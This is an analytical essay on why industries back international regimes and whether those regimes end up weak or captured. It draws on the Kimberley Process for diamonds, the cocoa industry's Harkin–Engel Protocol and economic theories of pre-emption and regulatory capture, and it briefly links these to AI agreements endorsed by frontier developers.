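# Industry-backed international regimes that ended up weak or captured

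## What the diamond scheme was for and how the industry came to support it

The Kimberley Process is an international certification scheme for rough (uncut and unpolished) diamonds. Governments launched it in 2003 to stop rebel armies from paying for their wars with diamonds. It is an international regime, meaning a set of rules and procedures, binding or not, by which states, firms or both agree to govern an activity across borders. It is industry-backed because the main firms it would govern and their trade body publicly supported it before governments adopted it.

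Global Witness, a campaign group based in London, played a key part in bringing the scheme about, and the diamond trade welcomed the result. In December 2011 the group resigned as an official observer, calling the scheme an "accomplice to diamond laundering", in which dirty stones are mixed with clean ones. The trade regretted its departure. Jewellery Business' *Global Witness quits Kimberley Process* reports that Avi Paz, president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses, acknowledged the group's nine years of work but wished it had changed its mind. The industry may have supported the scheme because it was lax enough to live with, or it may have wanted an effective scheme that somebody else kept from working. The scheme's origins lend some support to both explanations.

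### Two wars and a failed embargo

Angola's civil war began in 1975. The Soviet Union backed the government, and the United States backed UNITA, the rebel movement led by Jonas Savimbi. When the Cold War ended, the foreign funding stopped. UNITA rejected its defeat in the 1992 election, went back to war and relied increasingly on diamonds for money. Global Witness' *A Rough Trade*, the report that opened the campaign in December 1998, estimated that UNITA had controlled 60 to 70 per cent of Angola's diamond production since 1992 and had earned at least US$3.7 billion from it. That figure is rough, and the Economist Intelligence Unit had arrived at about US$1.5 billion for much of the period up to late 1996, but either sum was enough to pay for an army.

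In June 1998, the UN Security Council had already required states to keep out any Angolan diamond that lacked a certificate of origin from the Angolan government. UNITA kept selling diamonds, so the Council appointed a panel of experts to find out how. The panel's findings appeared in March 2000 as the *Report of the Panel of Experts on Violations of Security Council Sanctions*, usually called the Fowler Report after Robert Fowler, the Canadian ambassador who chaired the sanctions committee.

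The panel directed much of its criticism at Antwerp, which handled nearly 80 per cent of the world's rough diamonds. Dealers there did not have to register with the trade's own Diamond High Council. The High Council and the Belgian government had set up a diamond task force in 1999, but it had never met. People in the trade knew who was dealing in UNITA stones and generally neither exposed nor punished them. Importers also recorded the country a parcel had last come from, which was not necessarily the country that had mined it. Two thirds of Britain's recorded imports had passed through Switzerland. An embargo on one country's stones could hardly work when their recorded origin could change on the way, and this is a large part of the case for certifying rough diamonds from every country.

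The war in Sierra Leone brought the problem to much wider public attention. The Revolutionary United Front, a rebel force notorious for cutting off limbs and recruiting children, also sold diamonds, and Charles Taylor of Liberia gave it weapons and training in exchange for them. Partnership Africa Canada, a Canadian non-governmental organisation (NGO), documented the trade in a January 2000 report, *The Heart of the Matter*. Bieri (2009), in *The Quest for Regulating the Global Diamond Trade*, cites the campaigners' estimate that such diamonds made up about 15 per cent of the world's rough diamond trade in the mid to late 1990s.

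### How De Beers came round

De Beers was the obvious company to press because its Central Selling Organisation sorted, valued and sold around 80 per cent of the world's diamond production. It also bought stones on the open market, which helped keep prices up. Its annual reports recorded heavy buying of Angolan diamonds in years when UNITA held most of the mines. Global Witness asked De Beers to cut off any of its approved buyers who dealt in UNITA stones, and to tell governments and the UN about anyone who offered it Angolan diamonds. It also asked the main trading states to refuse imports unless the seller could prove that the stones did not come from combatants.

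In late 1999 Global Witness joined a German NGO and two Dutch relief organisations in Fatal Transactions, a campaign directed at people who buy diamond jewellery. The campaigners did not call for a boycott, which would have hurt Botswana, Namibia and South Africa, where diamond income had paid for growth in peacetime. Charmian Gooch, a founder of Global Witness, described the campaign in Rapaport's *Global Witness Is Watching* (1999) as anti-war rather than anti-diamond, and campaign literature urged shoppers to ask De Beers what controls it would introduce. But shoppers who saw photographs of amputees might stop buying diamonds anyway. Bieri, a sociologist who interviewed more than twenty officials from governments, NGOs and the trade, found that people in the industry feared a repeat of the campaign against fur.

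In 1999, before most of the trade had acted, De Beers stopped buying Angolan diamonds, except for the output of one mine that it was under contract to buy. The UN Security Council panel reported substantial anecdotal evidence that this and the company's other precautions had made UNITA's diamonds harder to sell and lowered their price. Anecdotal evidence is weak, but the panel was otherwise harshly critical of the trade and had no motive to flatter its largest firm. If the panel was right, a voluntary step by one dominant company, taken under public pressure, did some good before any certification scheme existed.

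Alex Yearsley, who negotiated for Global Witness, told Reuters Events that the media campaign and then the UN report forced De Beers to negotiate. Andrew Bone, who negotiated for De Beers, recalled early misgivings that faded once it was clear that both sides wanted to get rid of conflict diamonds. Both accounts can be true, because a company may need pressure to enter a negotiation and then find its own reasons to want a result.

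The talks began in May 2000 in the South African mining town of Kimberley. South Africa, Botswana and Namibia called the meeting because they worried that the scandal would ruin demand for their own clean stones. In July, at a congress in Antwerp, the trade founded the World Diamond Council to represent miners, dealers, cutters and jewellers together. Clive Wright (2012), who headed the British delegation, calls the council a "fig leaf" of wider representation in *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*. Its elected officers did the talking, while the De Beers people sat in the second row and settled matters during the breaks. Wright does not mean this as an accusation. In his account, De Beers had decided early to make the scheme happen, and its senior staff pressed the rest of the trade to support it. He had helped to run the negotiation and was plainly proud of it, which may colour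 his account. Still, the account fits the structure of the market, in which campaigners could persuade one company and that company could then persuade thousands of small family businesses.

In December 2000 the UN General Assembly backed the idea of a certification scheme in resolution 55/56. The UN did not run the negotiations, because governments, companies and NGOs all thought its involvement would slow the talks. Ministers adopted the final text at Interlaken, Switzerland, on 5 November 2002, thirty months after the first meeting. The participating states undertook to apply it from 1 January 2003.

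### What the industry wanted and what it offered

The industry mainly wanted to protect what a diamond means to the person who buys it. In *The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme*, a companion chapter to Wright's, Bone (2012) writes that a diamond symbolizes love and commitment, that its emotional value is whatever the consumer believes it to be, and that the industry wanted to keep diamonds from being associated with misery and war. Bone calls the scheme the industry's primary safeguard. A speaker quoted in the trade magazine JCK said that more wars were probably inevitable and that the scheme would give the industry "insulation" from them.

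A firm that wants insulation from a scandal may want to end its cause, or it may be content with a certificate that lets customers stop asking about it. Bone argues that the industry has more to gain than anyone else from a credible scheme. That is a fair point if customers can tell an effective scheme from an ineffective one, but most people in a jeweller's shop cannot.

In return, the industry agreed to government controls on every international shipment of rough stones and to shared trade statistics, and it contributed money, logistical help and expertise. Until then, the diamond trade outside command economies such as the Soviet Union's had operated without regulation for as long as anyone could remember, and many in it regarded government officials as intruders. The industry also offered a voluntary system of its own, in which sellers give written warranties, the companies' own auditors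 check the paperwork, and trade bodies punish offenders. The governments welcomed this offer in the preamble to the scheme's founding text.

Wright says that Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada, the two NGOs in the talks, had to compromise on the inspection and audit of the industry's books, and other NGOs accused them of selling out. In April 2002 a De Beers director praised the scheme's self-regulation in a speech, but Global Policy Forum noted that many critics had already declared it inadequate. DW's *Diamond Scheme Nears Completion Amid Skepticism* reports that near the end of the talks, a group of NGOs including Global Witness and Amnesty International protested that national controls still had no regular, independent monitoring. Global Witness therefore knew of at least one serious gap when it joined in 2003.

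### What counts as a conflict diamond

The scheme bars only conflict diamonds, which the Kimberley Process core document of 2002 defines as rough stones that rebels or their allies use to pay for conflict "aimed at undermining legitimate governments". The rest of the definition ties the term to UN Security Council resolutions on the subject and to General Assembly resolution 55/56. The Kimberley Process still uses this definition in late 2026, despite several attempts to widen it.

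The General Assembly's own wording was slightly different. *A Guide to the Kimberley Process* (2015), published by IMPACT (formerly Partnership Africa Canada), quotes it as covering stones that pay for the military activities of rebel movements, with attempts to overthrow governments as one example. The Kimberley negotiators added the rebels' allies, which could include a backer like Taylor, but made the attack on a legitimate government part of the definition. If a recognised government's soldiers kill miners and sell the stones, neither version covers those stones, because no rebel has profited.

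That choice reflected the wars of the 1990s, and it also suited governments, which did not want a rule that applied to them. According to the preamble, the scheme is meant both to promote peace and to keep conflict diamonds from harming the legitimate trade on which many developing countries depend. Protecting honest sellers was therefore one of its original purposes, and is not evidence that anyone has corrupted it.

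### Who decides

The scheme's participants are governments, and only they make its decisions. The European Union counts as one participant. The World Diamond Council and the NGOs attend as observers, without a vote. Both had more standing in the negotiations, where, Wright recalls, everyone's views carried equal weight. Observers still have influence. Davidson (2016), in *The Lion that Didn't Roar*, records that in 2010 the council chaired the committee of diamond experts and sat on the committees for monitoring, statistics and participation, and that Global Witness and Partnership Africa Canada also had committee seats. The scheme takes effect through the laws each participant passes at home, not through a binding treaty.

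Participants decide by consensus, including on changes to the core document and its definition of conflict diamonds. If they cannot agree, the chair holds consultations, but there is no provision for a vote. Davidson reports a long dispute over what "consensus" means. Some governments read it as unanimity, which gives each of them a veto. Ian Smillie, an expert on conflict diamonds, preferred the dictionary sense of general agreement and proposed a vote when agreement fails.

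The industry therefore backs the scheme but does not run it. Bone, a De Beers executive, has an interest in stressing this, but the rules support him. Customs officers and police enforce the scheme, and ministers decide who stays in it. He adds that the World Diamond Council wanted majority voting for many decisions, which would have made it easier to overrule a reluctant government. Because the industry has no vote, anyone who blames it for the scheme's failures has to show how else it caused them.

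Private companies have no vote in the scheme, but some of the governments that do vote are in the diamond business themselves. Russia's diamond company, Alrosa, belongs to the state. Wright remembers governments that were unwilling to let competitors see into their state-run diamond sectors. Belgium and Britain also had large diamond businesses at home to consider during the talks.

### Weak agreements and captured agreements

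Weakness and capture are separate faults in a regime, though people disappointed in one often allege both. An agreement is weak if it requires little beyond what its members would do anyway, or if it is not enforced. It is captured if its rules or enforcement serve the industry it governs, or some firms in that industry, at the expense of its stated purpose.

The 1998 embargo on UNITA's diamonds was weak without being captured. Its rules did not favour the trade, but UNITA still sold its stones under the protection of friendly governments such as Burkina Faso's. The trade did have some influence, since the panel attributed Antwerp's lax controls largely to the fear that dealers would take their business elsewhere. A scheme could also be captured without being weak. Suppose large mining companies proposed a costly laboratory test for every parcel of diamonds because small diggers could never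 afford it, and the scheme strictly enforced the requirement. This would help the large companies and harm the diggers while doing nothing more to keep money from rebels.

Firms may support strict rules because they fear something worse or because the rules hurt their rivals more, so an outsider cannot assume that the rules an industry supports are lax. A common suspicion is that firms endorse only rules that will not bind them. If that is right, industry-backed regimes should generally turn out weaker than regimes that industries fought, and the weakness should come from things the firms asked for. De Beers is at least a partial counterexample, since in 1999 it gave up real purchases under the threat of losing its customers. Judging whether it is typical requires looking at the wider record. The answer matters for any AI agreement endorsed by frontier developers, the companies that train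 the most capable general-purpose models.

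## Why firms support an agreement, and when support means weak rules

A company that wants to head off a law will ask for different rules from one that wants to hurt a competitor, though both may support the same agreement. De Beers was protecting what diamonds mean to buyers at a time when campaigners might have turned those buyers away. Economists and political scientists have described at least three other motives, each of which leads to a different expectation about how strict the rules will be.

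### Four reasons to sign

Most sceptics suspect pre-emption, the use of a voluntary scheme to make a binding law less likely. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett worked out when this is profitable for firms in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (1998; published in the Journal of Law and Economics in 2000). In their model, the firms in a polluting industry first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see the result and decide whether to organise and press for a law. If they do, both sides spend money to influence the government, and that contest determines the legal standard. The firms then produce and sell.

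The firms have room to bargain because lobbying is expensive for consumers. Let U(Z) be the benefit that consumers get from a level of clean-up Z. Let Z* be the level they could win by lobbying, m the cost of the campaign and f the cost of getting organised in the first place. Consumers stay out of politics if the voluntary level V satisfies

U(V) ≥ U(Z*) − m − f.

The firms need only offer the smallest V that meets this condition. Because m and f are positive, that offer can fall short of the law that consumers would have won.

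How much the firms offer depends on the threat of a law. If organising is so costly that nobody will ever lobby, they offer nothing. As organising gets cheaper they offer more, and sometimes they go beyond the law that would otherwise have passed, because this saves them their own lobbying costs. If organising becomes very cheap, they may stop volunteering and fight the law instead. Pre-emption therefore produces rules about as strict as the threat makes necessary, which are not always lax.

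Maxwell and colleagues tested this on seventeen toxic chemicals whose release no American law limited at the time. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. States with more conservation group members per head had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, even after they corrected for the possibility that pollution affects membership. Innes and Sam (2008) found that companies were also more likely to join a voluntary government programme for these chemicals in states with larger environmentalist constituencies.

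These results are consistent with pre-emption but don't prove it. From 1987 a federal law made companies report their releases, and some may have reduced them because the reports were embarrassing. Others may have found that pollution was a sign of inefficient production, one of the rationales Lyon lists in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon 2000) also treats some voluntary programmes as weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. In those cases the rules are lax because there was little threat for firms to pre-empt.

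Experiments provide better evidence on the mechanism. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, environmental activists and government officials about voluntary programmes that companies had joined. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry took part. Activists and officials responded this way even though one might expect them to recognise the tactic.

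Firms may also support an agreement to protect a shared reputation. When the public cannot tell the firms in an industry apart, one firm's disaster harms them all, a problem that Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett called a "reputation commons" in 2002. The standard example is the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's affiliate in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people and damaged the standing of chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. Careful firms can respond by raising everybody's standards or by making themselves easier to distinguish from the careless ones. If they choose common rules, they will want nearly every firm to join and strict rules on anything that could cause a scandal, but they have much less reason to care about harms that customers will never hear of.

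Firms may also support rules because the rules burden their rivals. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire their regulation and have it run for their own benefit, for instance through licences that keep newcomers out. In 1983 Bruce Yandle, also an economist, added that such rules often need two kinds of supporter, whom he called bootleggers and Baptists. Baptists wanted American states to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the law shut their legal competitors for a day. Neither group wanted a lax law, so where firms have this motive, we should expect strict rules whose costs fall mainly on small, new or foreign firms. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects the largest technology companies to shape AI rules in this way.

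The remaining motive is to replace a patchwork of rules. A company that sells in thirty countries may prefer one moderately strict standard to thirty different ones, even if some are lax, because it then needs only one design, one set of tests and one compliance department. E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian argued in 1985 that this helps to explain why American carmakers came to accept national emission standards in the 1960s, when individual states had begun to write their own. In such cases, the single standard will probably fall somewhere between the laxest and the strictest of the rules it replaces. Firms will push hardest for uniformity, and may accept a stricter standard to get it.

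### A toy model of the decision

These motives can be put into one inequality. This is a toy model with invented numbers, and it treats the industry as a single firm. The firm accepts a text if

a < pL + r,

where a is what the text would cost it, L is the cost of the law it fears, p is the probability of that law if there is no agreement, and r is the value of the reputation it gains. Suppose that L = 100, p = 0.3 and r = 5. The right-hand side is then 35, and the firm accepts any text that costs it less than 35. If p drops to 0.05, it accepts only texts that cost less than 10. Nothing about the firm has changed, but its endorsement now goes to a much weaker agreement.

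Burdening rivals and replacing a patchwork of rules adds a further gain, g, to the right-hand side. With p back at 0.3 and g = 70, the firm accepts any agreement that costs it less than 105, which is more than the feared law would have cost. A firm in this position might sincerely campaign for rules that look severe to outsiders.

Signing can lower p, the probability of a law, because legislators who see a signed agreement may decide that the problem is in hand and move on. The firm gladly accepts a text that costs it 25 when p is 0.3, but suppose p falls to 0.05 a year later. If the firm then quietly stops complying, it saves 25 and expects to lose only 10, of which 5 comes from the remaining risk of a law and 5 from damage to its reputation. It therefore has reason to stop, even if it signed in good faith. Continued compliance makes sense only if a breach would bring p back above 0.2, which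 requires someone to monitor the firm and a legislature willing to take the matter up again.

Maxwell and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that voluntary commitments bind, as when a firm builds cleaner equipment or sells an environmental group the legal right to dictate how it logs a forest. On that assumption, and if each side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works, they prove that successful pre-emption leaves both firms and consumers better off than a legislative fight would. This is a real argument for voluntary schemes, but it does not cover a pledge that the firm can drop once attention fades.

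In the model, *a* measures a rule's cost to the firm and not its benefit to the public, and the two can differ widely because a cheap rule can do a great deal of good and a costly one can do none.

### Why good compliance can mislead

Compliance can be a misleading measure of how well a regime works. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) argues that states choose which treaties to make, and mostly choose ones that they will find easy to keep. The paper was a reply to a group of scholars who had pointed out in the early 1990s that states mostly comply with their treaties although punishment is rare, and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

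They illustrated this with a story about school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut the music budget goes to concerts in two districts and counts the mistakes. Her own district's orchestras rehearse far less than the other's but make no more mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that her district's orchestras may be playing easier pieces.

The depth of an agreement is therefore what matters. Downs and colleagues measure it by comparing what the agreement demands with what states would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on deeper agreements, so those agreements need heavier punishment. In a worked example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent survives if a breach brings two periods of retaliation. Even permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent.

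The historical evidence is only suggestive. The SALT II arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had almost no means of enforcement, but it also let total nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and several signatories broke it. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons each, against a limit of 33,000. When trading nations agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also ended a losing government's power to veto the ruling against it.

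The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles from Europe and cut strategic arsenals are exceptions, because they were deep but had little enforcement. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to know what Moscow would have done without the treaties. This answer is reasonable, but it makes their thesis harder to refute.

The argument concerns states, but it applies fairly directly to companies. The texts that an industry endorses have already been selected, much as in the toy model, and the expensive ones tend to drop out. If 95 per cent of signatories then comply, the agreement may be working, or it may only have required very little. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of what the firms would have done without it. The same selection complicates any simple comparison of agreements that industries backed with agreements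 that they fought, because the strength of the outside threat affects both the firms' support and the strictness of the text.

### What it takes to prove capture

Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods argue in *The Politics of Global Regulation* (2009) that international rule-making serves the public rather than the regulated industry only when two conditions hold together. The institution that makes the rules must be open to everyone affected, follow fair procedures and work in public view, and there must be broad and lasting demand for good rules. That demand depends on people learning how bad rules harm them, often through a disaster, and on capable organisers and some shared idea of what better rules would look like.

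An open forum is not enough if only the industry keeps attending, and public anger without a proper forum tends to win a few concessions and then fade. Companies can be among the organisers, such as those most exposed to a scandal or those that already meet a high standard and want their competitors held to it. Mattli and Woods also stress that the pressure has to last through monitoring and enforcement, long after signing. The toy firm loses its reason to comply at this stage.

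Stigler took the bleaker view that industries control their regulators. That is hard to reconcile with the deregulation of airlines and trucking in the United States in the late 1970s and 1980s, which most of the companies protected by the old rules opposed.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss object to inferring capture merely because an industry gained from a rule. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a volume they edited, Carpenter complains that scholars often do this. He wants them to show three things: what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively to move it. Carpenter had earlier used a model to show how a regulator can look captured when it is not. A drug regulator that simply wants to avoid approving dangerous drugs may still favour older and larger companies, because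 it knows more about them.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, where industry influence makes regulation less useful but still better than nothing, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with something entirely different. Most people who accuse industry-backed schemes of capture do not specify which kind they mean. The distinction matters in practice because a weakly captured scheme may be worth repairing.

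### The chocolate industry's pledge

In 2000 and 2001, British television and American newspapers reported that boys were working as slaves on cocoa farms in Côte d'Ivoire, the world's largest producer. On 28 June 2001 the US House of Representatives voted 291 to 115 for an amendment by Eliot Engel, a New York Democrat, to set aside $250,000 for the Food and Drug Administration to develop a label for chocolate made without child slavery. Tom Harkin of Iowa was ready to take up the idea in the Senate. The chocolate industry hired two former Senate leaders, Bob Dole and George Mitchell, as lobbyists.

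The label never became law. On 19 September 2001, the industry's trade association and the heads of eight companies, including Hershey, Mars and Nestlé, signed the Harkin–Engel Protocol. They agreed to develop and apply industry-wide standards by 1 July 2005 for publicly certifying that cocoa came from farms free of the worst forms of child labour. In international law, that category covers slavery, trafficking and hazardous work. The protocol was voluntary and set no penalty for missing the deadline.

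The text was demanding on paper, because it called for certifying the output of a vast number of small farms in West Africa, which is much harder than designing a label. The toy model roughly predicts a demanding text here, since a large majority in the House had just made the threat of a law quite serious.

The companies missed the 2005 deadline, and the sponsors accepted a new target, a system that would cover half the cocoa-growing areas of Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana by July 2008. By then the industry was using "certification" to mean surveys, public reports and remedial projects for whole regions, so certification gave shoppers no assurance about any particular bar of chocolate. The system was still incomplete in 2008, and the sponsors extended the deadline again, to the end of 2010.

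In September 2010 the industry, the two African governments, the US Department of Labor, Harkin and Engel agreed on a new framework. It aimed to reduce the worst forms of child labour in the two countries' cocoa sectors by 70 per cent by 2020, through "joint efforts by key stakeholders". The companies had originally made a promise about their own product, but under the framework they shared responsibility for a social outcome with the two governments and other stakeholders. No single party could be said to have broken its word if the target was missed.

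The 70 per cent cut did not happen. The Department of Labor paid NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, for a survey of the 2018/19 season, which cost nearly $3.5 million according to Fortune (2020). NORC estimated that 1.56 million children were doing child labour in cocoa in the two countries, 95 per cent of them in hazardous work such as clearing land, carrying heavy loads or handling sharp tools. Among children in farming households in the cocoa areas, the share in cocoa-related child labour rose from 31 per cent in 2008/09 to 45 per cent. The share in hazardous work rose from 30 to 43 per cent, when a 70 per cent cut would have brought it down to 9 per cent.

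The survey method was disputed, which affects what one can conclude. The clearest account is the *Technical summary of 2018/9 NORC Survey* by the International Cocoa Initiative (ICI), a foundation that grew out of the protocol and gets part of its money from the industry. ICI therefore has an interest in a more favorable reading, but the technical points are sound. An independent expert group found that researchers had weighted the two earlier surveys wrongly and so overestimated the number of children. ConfectioneryNews (2020) compared the new figure of 1.56 million with an earlier 2.1 million and reported that numbers were lower than previously thought, but the expert group's finding rules out that comparison.

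Percentages are safer to compare, but neither available comparison covers all three surveys. Figures for all farming households can be compared only between 2008/09 and 2018/19, because the 2013/14 survey had sampling errors. Figures for cocoa-growing households can be compared only between 2013/14 and 2018/19, because the 2008/09 data lack some information. Over that shorter period, the share of children in cocoa-growing households who were in cocoa-related child labour showed no statistically significant change, and in 2018/19 it was half.

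Much of the ten-year rise seems to come from more farmers growing cocoa. The proportion of farming households that grew it rose from 55 to 86 per cent, and output rose by 62 per cent. Between 2008/09 and 2018/19, the share of all children who worked in cocoa rose from 31 to 45 per cent. Assuming that only cocoa growers' children work in cocoa, and that households are of similar size, the share among growers' children went from about 56 to about 52 per cent. These estimates are rough, though the second is close to the 50 per cent that NORC measured. They suggest that life for a child on a typical cocoa farm changed little, while many more children came to live on cocoa farms. Neither measure shows the 70 per cent reduction.

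Some company and government projects may have helped. NORC compared nine Ivorian communities that had received several kinds of assistance with nine similar ones that had received none. ICI reports that households in the assisted communities were 28 percentage points less likely to have a child in hazardous work. The sample of eighteen communities is very small, but the result weakens the argument that nothing could have been done.

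The sequence of events fits pre-emption well. The industry made a demanding promise when it faced a serious threat. The threat then receded, and each missed deadline led to a later or vaguer target. The protocol was a weak agreement by the definitions used here, because nobody enforced it.

It is harder to show that the agreement was captured. The industry plainly worked to replace the label with a voluntary pledge, which meets part of Carpenter's test, but it is less clear what the public interest required. A label designed for $250,000 might have been unreliable, or might have led chocolate makers to buy elsewhere and left poor farmers poorer. The survey also found that 94 per cent of the children working in cocoa worked for their parents or other relatives. Their situation was mostly different from the slavery that had alarmed Congress, so a label against slavery might have done little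 for them. Farrell (2026), in *Responsible sourcing programmes of chocolate companies have failed the stress test*, argues that corporate commitments cannot address farmers' poverty at all. If that is right, the companies promised something they could not have delivered alone.

The binding rules that cocoa exporters now face come from the European Union and mainly concern deforestation. In October, Africa Intelligence's *Accra and Abidjan go separate ways on cocoa* (2026) reported that the EU was three months away from requiring cocoa sold there to be sustainable and traceable to its geographical origin. Lawmakers had already postponed the rules twice. Exporters have been asking small farmers for permission to map their land, and *West Africa cocoa sector struggles to meet EU anti-deforestation rules* (Ezeamalu and Angel, 2026) describes a Nigerian farmer who was at first reluctant. The regulators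 in Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, whose governments shared the 2010 target, are preparing separately.

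## Who certifies a diamond, and what the certificate proves

The Kimberley Process core document defines a Kimberley certificate as a forgery-resistant document that identifies a shipment of rough diamonds as complying with the scheme. Unlike the cocoa industry's certification, it travels with a particular parcel. A government office usually issues the certificate, which is only as reliable as that office's knowledge of where the stones came from.

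### From the river to the capital

Owners of industrial diamond mines can guard them because the sites are compact, but artisanal diggers wash gravel by hand along rivers, over areas that nobody can fence. In *From Conflict to Illicit*, Obale (2016) followed the diggers' stones through eastern Cameroon for Partnership Africa Canada. The Bombe River there separates Cameroon from the Central African Republic, whose diamonds the Kimberley Process had banned in May 2013 after rebels overthrew the government. Diamonds from the Cameroonian bank could therefore get a certificate that was unavailable to diamonds from the opposite bank.

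When Obale's team visited in March 2016, up to 50 people were digging at a site on the Cameroonian side, 27 of them refugees from the republic. The site manager had a licence but none of the diggers did, and neither he nor they had heard of the Kimberley Process. Across Cameroon, fewer than a tenth of artisanal miners had registered. The manager supplied equipment, fuel and food in return for a large share of the stones. Every Thursday he also bought diamonds at the village market from miners who had paddled across the river.

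The next buyer is a licensed trader, who records the stones' weight and value on a receipt and declares their origin himself. One trader told Obale that he bought from refugees and sometimes travelled to Bangui, the republic's capital, to buy more, which Cameroonian law forbade. His travel document gave the purpose of the trip as a family visit. He sold to a buying house, a company licensed to export, which asked for no proof of origin beyond his receipt. A manager at the region's largest buying house said that he bought from anyone with a valid receipt and had no duty to ask for more, since he was not an enforcement officer. Once a licensed house has bought the stones, they count as Cameroonian production.

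Local officials were supposed to inspect the mines and stamp the receipts, but four of them covered an area about half the size of Belgium. A man who offered diamonds to Obale's team said one of these officials could supply valid export papers. The official denied it.

In Yaoundé, Cameroon's capital, a government office confirms the origin by checking these same documents. It values the stones and collects the tax. The minister of mines signs the certificate, and the parcel leaves in a sealed container. The certificate is genuine, but its only evidence of origin may be what a trader wrote on a receipt.

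Trade figures can sometimes expose this kind of fraud, because a country that exports more diamonds than it can mine has to explain the difference. This check could not work in Cameroon, because officials in the east had stopped reporting what the mines produced and the government reported its export figures as production, so the two figures would match.

The founding rules allow most of this. In the Kimberley Process core document, licensing every digger, keeping buyers' records for five years and opening parcels on arrival are only recommendations that governments should take into account "where appropriate". While the scheme was still being negotiated, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, objected that the design had no formal risk assessment and made many controls optional, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *U.S. Government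 Report Criticizes Kimberley Process*. In 2006 the participants agreed that governments should spot-check diggers' licences, but Obale found that nobody did so at the site on the Bombe.

Smugglers cannot have laundered many diamonds with genuine Cameroonian certificates. Cameroon exported fewer than 8,000 carats between January 2013 and March 2016, while the Central African Republic had produced 365,917 carats in 2012 alone. Most smugglers seem to have avoided Cameroon's officials because the government charged an export tax of 24.5 per cent, against 3 per cent in Côte d'Ivoire. Others forged Cameroonian certificates, and fakes covering 4,523 carats turned up abroad in the first half of 2016.

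### Customs, sorting and cutting

The importing government must refuse any parcel without a certificate, keep the original available for three years, and confirm to the exporting government that the parcel arrived. A missing confirmation can reveal that a parcel was diverted. Customs officers have to recognise dozens of different certificates, since each participant designs its own. The World Diamond Council attributes this to deliberately vague wording in the General Assembly's resolution of 2000.

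Rich countries did not always apply these rules well. GAO's *Conflict Diamonds* (2006) found that American customs officers checked the documents for every shipment of rough stones but opened few parcels. Random inspections covered less than 1 per cent of shipments a year. On two occasions, officers inspected every rough diamond import at New York's Kennedy Airport and found that importers mostly complied. In 2004 American importers confirmed receipt of only 2 per cent of shipments from Belgium, while importers elsewhere confirmed 95 per cent. The American figure rose to 18 per cent in 2005 and to 35 per cent by June 2006, after the State Department began sending importers reminders that April.

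On exports, the United States blurred the line between government certification and self-certification, in which a firm or state declares that it meets the standard and nobody independent checks. A private body run by people the diamond industry selected produced the American certificates, and 17 licensed companies issued them. Two freight companies that issued about half of the certificates in 2005 told GAO that they never looked inside the parcels and relied on a statement signed by the exporter. No government agency opened the parcels either, and one trading partner received 26 American certificates that had been changed with correction fluid. Belgium, Canada and Sierra Leone each had a government office certify exports. The American agencies accepted GAO's recommendations and, JCK reported, later described in writing the changes they had made.

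Once a parcel has cleared customs in Antwerp or Dubai, a dealer opens it and sorts the stones by size, shape and quality, mixing them with stones from other countries. If the dealer then exports a new parcel, the country where the sorting took place issues a new certificate. The core document calls this a parcel of mixed origin, and the certificate need not name the countries where the stones were mined. The new certificate relies on the earlier ones, so a smuggled stone that was certified in Africa now has a valid certificate from a major trading centre. Sorting is an ordinary and necessary part of the trade, so this loophole is hard to close without tracking individual stones.

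Most rough diamonds then go to India, which cuts and polishes more than 90 per cent of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough stones in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). The scheme does not cover the stones after they are cut, because its rules apply only to rough diamonds that cross a border. Each certificate covers a shipment rather than a single stone. A workshop may divide one shipment among many cutters and sell the polished stones to many buyers. No polished diamond has its own Kimberley certificate, so a jeweller who calls a ring "Kimberley certified" can mean at most that its diamond crossed a border as a rough stone in a certified shipment.

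### The sentence on the invoice

The System of Warranties, which the industry offered during the negotiations, is meant to cover the rest of a diamond's journey. Whenever one business sells rough diamonds, polished diamonds or diamond jewellery to another, the seller prints a sentence on the invoice. In the original version, the seller stated that the stones came from legitimate sources not involved in funding conflict, and guaranteed them as conflict free "based on personal knowledge and/or written guarantees" from the supplier. The supplier's guarantee rested in turn on an earlier supplier's, and so on back to the rough stones and their certificates.

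The World Diamond Council's *System of Warranties* acknowledges that each seller relies on the integrity of the previous warranty, and that the system is not in itself a business standard because it lacks measurable benchmarks that somebody can audit. But in the core document, the governments had described warranties that independent auditors would verify company by company. Auditors whom the firm chooses and pays are supposed to match the warranties it received with those it issued. This can reveal a missing invoice, but not where a diamond came from. A trade body can expel a firm that breaks the rules, which is a serious threat to a dealer who trades in a diamond exchange.

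The World Diamond Council revised the system through guidelines issued in 2018 and launched the new version publicly in September 2021. Sellers now also confirm that they follow the guidelines, which cover human rights, labour rights, corruption and money laundering. To use the new sentence, a company must register online and complete a yearly questionnaire about its own conduct. The council's *How to implement the SoW* (2024) tells companies that the identification number they then receive "serves as proof" of their compliance.

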